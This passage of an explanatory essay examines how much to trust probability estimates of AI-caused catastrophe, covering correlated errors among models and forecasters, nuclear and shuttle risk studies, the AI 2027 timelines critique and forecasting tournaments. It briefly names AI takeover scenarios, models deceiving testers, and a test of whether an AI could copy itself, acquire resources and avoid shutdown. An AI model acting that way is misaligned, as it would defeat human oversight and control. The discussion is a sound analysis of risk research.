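If the errors in people's estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, three hundred estimates provide less information than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper limits on the equivalent number of independent sources "remarkably low".

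*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derives the same expression for experts who give probabilities. Suppose two reliable experts start from even odds, study separate evidence, and reach 70% and 80%. Their odds are 7 to 3 and 4 to 1, which multiply to 28 to 3, so anyone who trusts both should give the claim a probability of 90%, higher than either expert does. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95, Kahn's formula gives only 76%. (Kahn's figure for the independent case is 88%, because it includes a discount for overconfidence that the 76% appears to omit.) Likewise, two sceptics at 30% and 20% justify an estimate of 10% if they are independent, but about 24% if their errors have a correlation of 0.95.

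Correlation also makes unanimity much less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all fourteen are wrong on about one question in twenty million. If the simulated variables behind their answers have a correlation of 0.5, all fourteen are wrong on about one in 66.

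Nobody can measure r for estimates of p(doom), because measuring it requires many similar questions with known answers. But researchers have measured r for language models, which have also begun to give estimates of AI risk.

### What 241 language models agreed on

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. In November 2026, Kauk asked each model for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each model also gave a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk queried every model five times at each reasoning setting it offered, without web access.

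The models' median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Each model's figure is an average of five runs, which slightly narrows the models' spread, but Kauk's reliability figures imply that single answers would still have a standard deviation of only about six percentage points, against 23 for the researchers. Loss of control over AI was the main cause in 88% of the models' answers.

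More reasoning barely changed the models' best estimates but increased the uncertainty around them. The upper end of the 90% interval was 2.7 points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at medium. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the low end of the price range to 13.2% for one at the high end. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher.

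Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect human writing, including published surveys, and choices developers made in training, so he doesn't regard them as independent judgements. He warns that the models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people, but he leaves open whether more capable models are starting to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities.

Shared training text is a plausible explanation for the agreement. Surveys, experts, researchers or similar sources are mentioned in 18% of the explanations, and may have influenced other answers too. But the estimates clustered near 10%, so they weren't simply copied from the 2023 survey, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. They may reflect other published figures, or training that favored moderate answers to alarming questions. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers withhold published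 figures from training. An easier check would be to ask about an invented risk that nobody has written about. If the answers still clustered near 10%, published estimates of AI risk couldn't be the whole explanation.

Work on other tasks shows that models from different companies often make errors on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check labels for online shopping data.

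| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 21 judges, some from the same model family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

If errors about AI risk were correlated to the same degree, Kauk's 241 models would provide as much evidence as two to five independent ones. This is only a rough guide, because judging sentences is very different from forecasting an unprecedented event. The cause of the correlation is also uncertain. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors,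 even when their developers and designs differed. Hossain and colleagues also found strong correlation between models from different companies and couldn't identify its cause.

The narrow range of the models' answers doesn't show that they are accurate. An error that all the models share moves every answer by the same amount, so it doesn't widen the range. The models would agree just as closely if the right figure were 1% or 50%. Even if they had all read the same text and reasoned about it perfectly, together they would supply only one good reading of it. Someone who combines the models' 10% with the human estimates the models learned from would partly count those estimates twice, as the court does with the eyewitness.

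### A lecture audience at Harvard

In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's answers to nearly the same question that Kauk used, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both before and after the event. Their median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' median.

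The added assumption may have raised the answers, and Kestin and Soares also point out that the audience had chosen to attend an event with a provocative title. If one person in ten thinks the risk is high, and those people are ten times as likely as others to attend, they will make up 53% of the audience. Surveying a larger audience wouldn't correct this, even if everyone in it had formed their opinion alone. The formula for the effective number assumes that errors average zero, but self-selection can push that average up or down.

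After the event, the median was in the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people had raised their estimates and six had lowered them. Those who had known little about the subject changed their estimates most, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares interpret the changes as updated beliefs, though they acknowledge that some people may have felt social pressure. Either way, the twenty-nine had all just heard the same arguments. Their increases show how persuasive those arguments were to a willing audience, but don't add twenty-nine new reasons to expect a catastrophe.

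### Sempere's doubts about high estimates

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks selection affects which arguments people discover and spread, as well as who makes up the audience. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), he gives this as one reason he is uneasy about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He also thinks that the community concerned with AI risk has problems in how it forms beliefs, and that long chains of reasoning with imprecise concepts should leave people less certain. He still considers the risk important, but believes something has gone wrong when people treat catastrophe as almost certain.

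Arithmetic supports his concern about arguments. Suppose a conclusion is false, but each person who looks for a persuasive argument for it has a 5% chance of finding one. If a hundred people look independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. The existence of a persuasive argument would be almost no evidence for the conclusion, and you would have to examine the argument itself. Community pressure can similarly make opinions weaker evidence. If someone's friends, employer and funders all take the danger seriously, she may be reluctant to say "2%", so her silence is only weak evidence that she agrees with them.

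But selection also affects sceptics. Companies that sell AI have the motive and the money to look for reassuring arguments. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may avoid working on it, and Kestin and Soares mention career choice as a possible reason for low estimates among AI researchers. Funders have also paid for criticism of their own views, as in the contest that Bates entered. Nobody has measured these pressures well enough to determine the direction of the overall bias.

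Selection also doesn't refute any particular argument. Carlsmith's claim that training doesn't directly control a system's objectives is true or false regardless of who paid for his report. Sempere's point is a good reason to give less weight to how many people accept a conclusion, but a weaker reason to doubt a step that a reader has checked against the best objections.

His concern about imprecise concepts does apply to individual steps, because a word can change its meaning between them. "Strategically aware" could mean that a system can describe how people gain power, or that it can pursue power over several years. Suppose there is a 90% chance of building the first kind and a 40% chance of building the second. If only the second kind could take over, and would do so half the time, the risk is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The weaker definition gives the same answer, because a takeover would follow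 in only about 22% of cases where such systems are built, and 0.9 × 0.22 is also about 20%. But using the weak meaning in the first step and the strong one in the second gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, while doing the opposite gives 0.4 × 0.22 = 9%. Asking more people wouldn't reveal either mistake if they all switched meanings in the same way.

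## What happens when chained judgements are built into formal risk models?

Engineers have put judged probabilities into formal models of accidents since the 1970s, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They draw a diagram of how an accident could happen, estimate the probability of each failure in it, and combine the estimates. Some of the results have since been tested against how reactors and spacecraft performed. Several groups have built similar models for AI, but with far less data.

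### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. A safety system works or fails at each branch, so each path through the tree is a chain of conditional probabilities, like Carlsmith's six premises. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Probabilities multiply when several things must all fail, and small probabilities roughly add up when any one failure is enough.

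Suppose a nuclear plant loses grid power once every ten years on average. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100, and a switch that fails one time in 10,000. If backup power fails, there is a 20% chance that the operators can't restore power before the reactor core is damaged.

The fault tree gives the chance that backup power fails. If the generators fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Adding 0.0001 for the switch gives 0.0002. The event tree then gives a yearly probability of core damage of 0.1 × 0.0002 × 0.2 = 0.000004, or once in 250,000 years.

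Now suppose that one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both machines, such as contaminated fuel. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance that both generators fail rises to 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, and core damage is now expected about once in 42,000 years, six times as often as before, although neither generator has become less reliable. An analyst can also leave out a branch, which readers seldom notice, as the experiment with the car that wouldn't start showed.

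### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full-scale assessment of this kind was the US Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of 1975. A team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen combined the probabilities of many chains of component failures. Some officials had been uneasy about the plan. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes one of them, Stephen Hanauer, asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

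Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that this figure could be wrong by a factor of five. Three years later, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Their reasons included thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. They declined to say how much larger than five the factor should be.

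One of their examples involved three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. Each had a one in 10,000 chance of failing. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred disables all three, the chance is one in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two figures, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶), which is one in a billion. The ordinary average would have been one in two million, about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues thought the lower figure absurd and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

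The reviewers also compared the study's estimates with operating experience. In 659 reactor-years, staff had found the whole emergency shutdown system out of action once, during a test at a German reactor. From this, they calculated that the system would fail about six times in every 100,000 times it was needed, which was four to five times the study's estimate.

Other experts disagreed about the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compares the panel's findings with two reviews from the power industry's research institute. It concludes that the study's average risk was probably 12 times too high, but also that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. A later paper, *WASH-1400* (1981), cites an industry report's view that the bounds were perhaps understated, though not necessarily "greatly". So even the study's defenders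 mostly agreed that it was overconfident and disputed by how much.

In early 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. That March, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. If the yearly risk per reactor was one in 20,000, the probability of a melt in the first 500 reactor-years was about 2.5%. At the top of the study's stated range, it was about 12%, and one accident can't settle which figure was right.

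The accident supports the study's diagrams more than its overall risk estimate. It began with a routine disturbance, then a stuck valve let coolant escape and operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had identified disturbances, small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, the Lewis panel had complained that regulators were neglecting them.

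### One in 100,000 or one in 100

The physicist Richard Feynman found a much larger disagreement when he helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. He pointed out that, at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

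The shuttle flew 135 times, and two were lost with their crews. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been. Two losses are too few to determine the rate precisely, and they are reasonably compatible with anything from about one in 550 to one in 19. The flights after Challenger are a fairer test, because Feynman wrote after it exploded. One of those 110 flights was lost.

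Managers had argued that a crewed vehicle must be more reliable than earlier rockets. The engineers' range was closer to the historical record compiled by a safety officer, which showed 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights. Feynman thought a failure rate of one in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might get it slightly below one in 100. He counted 16 serious failures of the main engines in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and three in the second, so he guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for 500 seconds per mission, so that is one per 500 missions for each engine.

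Feynman also criticised a mathematical model of how hot gas eroded the rubber seals that failed on Challenger. The model used a curve fitted to data from a similar material, and some measured points were twice or half the predicted value. He wrote that there was "nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer".

The engineers could count how often valves, pumps and engines failed, test parts until they broke, and look for near misses in thousands of rocket flights and hundreds of reactor-years. Someone estimating the chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI can measure how often today's models deceive a tester or break a rule, but has no record of superhuman systems trying to take power or of how often people stopped them.

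Lewis and colleagues considered subjective probabilities necessary and appropriate for individual steps, if they came from people with experience of similar events. They noted that nobody on Rasmussen's team had just guessed the overall chance of a core melt. They saw a risk of very large error where nobody had any relevant experience, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel, and they wanted extra caution about any result that depended on such a step. Nobody has experience of the kinds of events in Carlsmith's later premises either.

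### Adding up confidence in a safety case

Companies in several industries must now write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a safety case's conclusion from confidence in its parts. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of these methods for NASA. They made slight changes to the proposers' own worked examples and looked for absurd results. They found such results for nine methods, and for the other three they lacked an example they could reproduce or adapt.

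In one case, an engineer argues that a system is safe because its designers have dealt with all 21 of its hazards. An assessor divides a total of 1 among "sufficient", "insufficient" and "uncertain" for each piece of evidence. When all the evidence is fairly good, the whole argument scores 0.801 for sufficiency. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that scored 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.90 for insufficiency, the overall score fell only to 0.765.

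The system is safe only if its designers have dealt with every hazard, so the weakest part should limit the total score. The method instead works much like an average, letting twenty good results outweigh one terrible one. Graydon and Holloway relabelled nineteen of the hazards with good results as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it. The score dropped from 0.765 to 0.079, so an arbitrary choice about how to divide the argument had affected it far more than the bad evidence had.

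In another method, doubts about whether the engineers had found all the hazards barely affected the result. Cutting confidence that their list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%.

Safety engineers have since avoided these counterexamples by calculating upper and lower limits instead of a single figure. The chance that at least one claim in a set is false can't be lower than the largest individual doubt or higher than the sum of the doubts, no matter how the claims are related. Six claims that are each 95% likely therefore have a joint probability between 70% and 95%. Six claims that are each 50% likely when considered separately have a joint probability between 0 and 50%. Both answers to the earlier puzzle about a shared unknown, 1.6% and 13.1%, fall in that range. To narrow the range, an author has to show how the claims depend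 on one another.

Researchers have begun to apply this approach to the most capable AI models. In 2025, one team used it on an argument that a model could not help with serious cyberattacks. They found it hard to put meaningful numbers on their confidence, but the attempt helped them improve the argument.

Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests of whether such numbers can be trusted. Different assessors should give the same argument similar scores, equally good arguments about one system should score about the same, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. AI researchers could run the first two tests now. The third requires a record of accidents, and no such record exists for existential catastrophes from AI.

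### Cowen's demand for a model

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who warned of an AI catastrophe had never produced a proper formal model of it. He contrasted them with climate scientists, who have published many models for others to criticise, and urged them to submit their arguments to the same scrutiny.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project had already tried to map the argument. Its 147-page report from 2022 breaks the risk into a large network of questions and shows how the answers affect one another. The network was mostly qualitative and still incomplete when the team published it. People on the project also found it surprisingly hard to work out where experts disagreed. This is probably not what Cowen had in mind, since a map of questions doesn't predict anything that could turn out wrong. But filling the network with numbers would have required many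 more of the same judgements that people already make about p(doom).

More recent work models narrower harms. SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, has published studies since 2025 that divide AI-assisted cyberattacks into steps. Experts look at how well a model does on a set of hacking tasks, then estimate how much it would help an attacker at each step. Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year. If experts think a new model would raise the number of attempts to 150 and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $12 million a year.

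In a model like this, researchers can take the baseline from police and insurance records and check the experts' estimates against the next year's records. The weakest step is inferring real attacks from a test score, because a model that solves hacking puzzles may help a criminal a great deal or hardly at all. Models of AI takeover have the same weakness, but they also lack a baseline and yearly records to check estimates against.

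### The AI 2027 timelines model

The most widely discussed formal model in this field covers only the beginning of the chain. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI could become superintelligent in 2027, with government policy determining whether it then kills everyone. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had both reviewed Carlsmith's report. They supported the scenario with simulations of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

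The simpler of their two models uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a given success rate. The simulation starts in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Each forecaster chooses the horizon that would indicate a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic six weeks. The simulation calculates when the horizon reaches that length, adds a few months for costs to fall, and then shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up AI research. It repeats this many times with different random values to produce a range of dates.

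The shape of the growth curve has a large effect on the answer. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to steady doubling and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A critic who writes as titotal, a computational physicist, worked out the consequences of that second curve. With an initial doubling time of T and a reduction of α per doubling, the time needed for n doublings is

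t = T × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

As n grows, the total time for n doublings approaches T/α but never passes it. With T at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, AI completes infinitely many doublings in 45 months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) points out that the starting horizon then hardly matters. When a Reddit user changed it in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035. Making up that difference requires about 36 extra doublings. These would take more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each, but the accelerating curve completes its first 36 doublings in 44 months.

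The table compares the two curves with METR's long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. All three start at 15 minutes, and none includes the extra speed-up from AI research.

| Months from the start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| 36 | 9 hours | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
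| 45 | 22 hours | 256 hours | Infinite |

After 18 months the two faster curves differ by less than a factor of two, which measurement error could hide. After 36 months they differ by a factor of about 150. We therefore can't tell from early measurements which curve we are on, although the forecast depends on it.

titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. They fit almost equally well, but one reaches an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves in all, each with an argument that someone could make for it, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to about ten years away, or never. titotal doesn't endorse any of them, and doesn't claim that they are equally likely.

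### The reply and the revisions

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal for the critique and paid a $500 reward for the mistakes titotal had found. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely didn't represent their model's typical results, and they dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They had meant to include every important factor, even those without data, and thought their model was still the least bad available.

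The argument for an accelerating curve is that each tenfold increase in task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Lifland thinks going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. titotal doubts this, partly because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Neither side has measurements that could settle the disagreement.

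Lifland had also been revising the model before the critique appeared. The new version allowed for uncertainty about how much faster each doubling becomes, and often delayed the acceleration until horizons were longer. Its median dates were 2029 and 2030, with a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland said someone who ruled out inherent acceleration but accepted his other choices would still get a probability above 10%. So the disputed curve affects the result considerably but isn't the only reason the model gives early dates.

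Outsiders took different views. *The practical value of flawed models* defends the use of such models, although its author had set the probability of accelerating growth to about zero when experimenting with the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. This is a fair complaint about details, since a forecaster may have good reasons to expect a trend to change. But the forecast then depends on those reasons, and running more simulations does not strengthen them.

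A later self-assessment of the scenario's predictions for 2025 found that measured progress was slower than predicted. This is useful evidence about the general pace of progress, but it isn't yet enough to distinguish between the curves in the table. It also isn't evidence about whether a superhuman coder would lead to a catastrophe.

### Assumptions that a critic can test

titotal could find these problems because the authors had published their code and assumptions. Someone who simply announces "2027" can't be checked in this way. One of titotal's tests was to run the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made research on algorithms only 3% to 30% faster. The authors had used his estimate as an input without noticing that their equation contradicted it.

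The forecasters' preferred model was more elaborate. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then adds about two years for a series of further obstacles. The written description includes a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which reaches the human level between early 2026 and early 2027, but titotal found that the simulation never uses it. The forecasters entered dates by hand, and Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland replied that the fitted curve had informed his judgement, and that forecasters should be free to adjust a trend for other things they know. That is reasonable, but a reader who saw the graph could easily have thought that his dates were calculated from the data.

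Sensitivity tests, which change one assumption to see how much the answer changes, can also mislead if the changes are too small. The authors assumed that scores on RE-Bench would level off at 2.0. They tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the forecast barely changed. But all of those ceilings are above 1.5, their estimate of the best human score. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach that score and the superhuman coder would never arrive. The authors had good grounds for rejecting so low a ceiling, since known solutions already scored 1.0 and they expected better ones to be possible, but those grounds came from their knowledge of the tasks rather than from the sensitivity test.

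Simulation cannot reveal a pathway that the model leaves out. titotal lists several influences that the timelines model omits, including regulation, investment and the supply of training data. The Lewis panel faced the same problem with reactors and accepted that no fault tree can be complete. Several members were somewhat reassured that no important new type of accident had appeared in hundreds of reactor-years, but others still had a "nagging" worry that one would. For cases with too little data, the panel recommended using the diagrams to find out how accidents could happen, stating the limits of current knowledge, and giving bounds where a single number would be unsupported.

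## Have people who give such probabilities been accurate?

When no data support a step in a chain, its probability can be no better than the judgement of the person who gave it. Researchers can test that judgement on other questions whose answers are now known. Skilled forecasters do well on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but nobody has found a way to use that record to tell how accurate their forecasts of extinction are.

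### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the events she rates at 80% happen, about 10% of those she rates at 10%, and so on. Tournament organisers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and forecasters can lower theirs both by being better calibrated and by better telling likely events from unlikely ones.

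Suppose it rains on eight days out of ten. A forecaster who says 80% every day scores 0.04 on each wet day and 0.64 on each dry one, an average of 0.16. Always saying 100% would average 0.20, and always saying 50% would average 0.25. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but someone who could also tell which two days would be dry would score close to 0.

The Brier score distinguishes poorly between small probabilities. If an event has a true chance of p and someone says q, the error worsens her expected score by (q − p)². Saying 60% instead of 80% worsens it by 0.04, while saying 5% instead of 1% worsens it by only 0.0016. Yet a fivefold error in one step of a chain changes the product fivefold. A person can therefore have an excellent record on ordinary questions and still be unable to tell 1% from 5%.

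Nobody can build up a track record of forecasting human extinction. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores will be 0.01 and 0.0001, where lower is better. But both expected survival, so it favours the second person by only 0.99 to 0.90, enough to move an undecided observer from 50% to 52%. If humanity dies out, the first person will have given that outcome ten times the probability the second did, but nobody will be left to compare their forecasts. Survival is strong evidence only against people who were nearly certain of extinction. If one person gives extinction by 2030 a 95% chance and another gives it 1%, survival will favour the second by about 20 to 1, although some philosophers would discount this because only survivors can check.

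### Forecasts over decades

Tetlock began studying forecasters in the 1980s, when he noticed that highly respected analysts often disagreed fundamentally about the cold war (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over roughly two decades he collected some 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as extending the recent trend. About 15% of the events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened, so near-zero probabilities for steps in a chain may also be too low. Superforecasters later did much better in tournaments, but mostly on questions that resolved within about a year.

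Tetlock and three colleagues have since examined forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time on the topics where expertise gave no advantage. Such evidence is scarce because few researchers or gamblers will wait decades for it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post on open problems in forecasting, calls a study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot".

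Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, so a forecaster can often predict them correctly by assuming that most things will stay as they are. That assumption will lead to poor forecasts about AI if it develops as fast as the people who fear a catastrophe expect.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the largest attempt to bring forecasters and experts together on these questions. The institute, which Tetlock helped to found, recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. They worked in four stages from June to October 2022. They first forecast alone, then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts. These teams were then merged into mixed teams, and in the last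 stage each mixed team read another's forecasts and reasons.

The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's accuracy. For questions about 2100, they also rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's answers. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, but a group that shares a mistake can still receive the full reward for those predictions.

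By the end of a structured debate, superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.1% and the chance that it would cause extinction at 0.38%, according to the Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The online reference site Longterm Wiki gives the median expert's figure for extinction as 3%, about eight times as high, and says that months of debate produced minimal convergence. The participants had read the other side's arguments and had money at stake on persuading them, so more debate of the same kind seems unlikely to settle the matter.

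Other forecasters have given much higher numbers. In 2023 a group of nine put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times, thinks predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", though she suspects the superforecasters are closer to the truth. But disagreement alone doesn't show that everyone is clueless, since one group may be better at forecasting. The tournament included short-term questions partly to test this.

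### Thirty-eight questions with answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

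The two groups did differ on AI, though both underestimated progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
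| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But general progress in language models drove all four. If they are counted as one surprise, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

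On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect rapid change.

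Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each person's accuracy on the short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risk from AI, and found correlations close to zero. This result is uncertain, because with 169 people, chance could hide a true correlation of about 0.15 in either direction, and 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly. Still, for now, a good short-term record is a poor reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, or the reverse.

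Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, object that such estimates don't come from a validated method. They aren't hostile to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel on AI. The tournament supports their objection, since checking short-term accuracy was the most obvious way to validate the long-term estimates, and so far it hasn't validated them.

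Superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress give them a reason to raise their estimates of risk, but how much depends on how strongly progress affects risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its panel's estimates from May and June 2026 of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert's estimate is 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. By that measure, switching from expecting slow progress to expecting fast progress would raise the estimate only fivefold. Superforecasters also mainly doubted the later premises of Carlsmith's argument, about damage and disempowerment, and better benchmark scores aren't direct evidence about those.

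Forecasters disagree about what went wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, some experts see one large error that affected many related questions at once, and expect results to return to normal. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly works badly for AI. A question that resolves in 2030 may help to decide between these explanations. The question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

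### Looking for an event that would change minds

The institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out why people disagreed (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). A "concerned" group of domain experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The groups looked together for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Each crux had to resolve by 2030. One was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

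Neither group moved far towards the other. Participants expected that resolving one of the best cruxes would narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. The groups were closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at some time in the next thousand years. The sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely things might go wrong.

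Good cruxes are scarce partly because an event can raise a person's probability of catastrophe to at most her starting probability divided by the chance she gave that event. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% and gives an alarming test result a 10% chance can rise to at most 1.2% if it happens. To rise to 10%, she must have given the result no more than a 1.2% chance. So only events she considers very unlikely can bring her near the concerned group's view. Someone in that group who starts at 20%, by contrast, could fall to 1% after a reassuring event that she had thought up to 81% likely.

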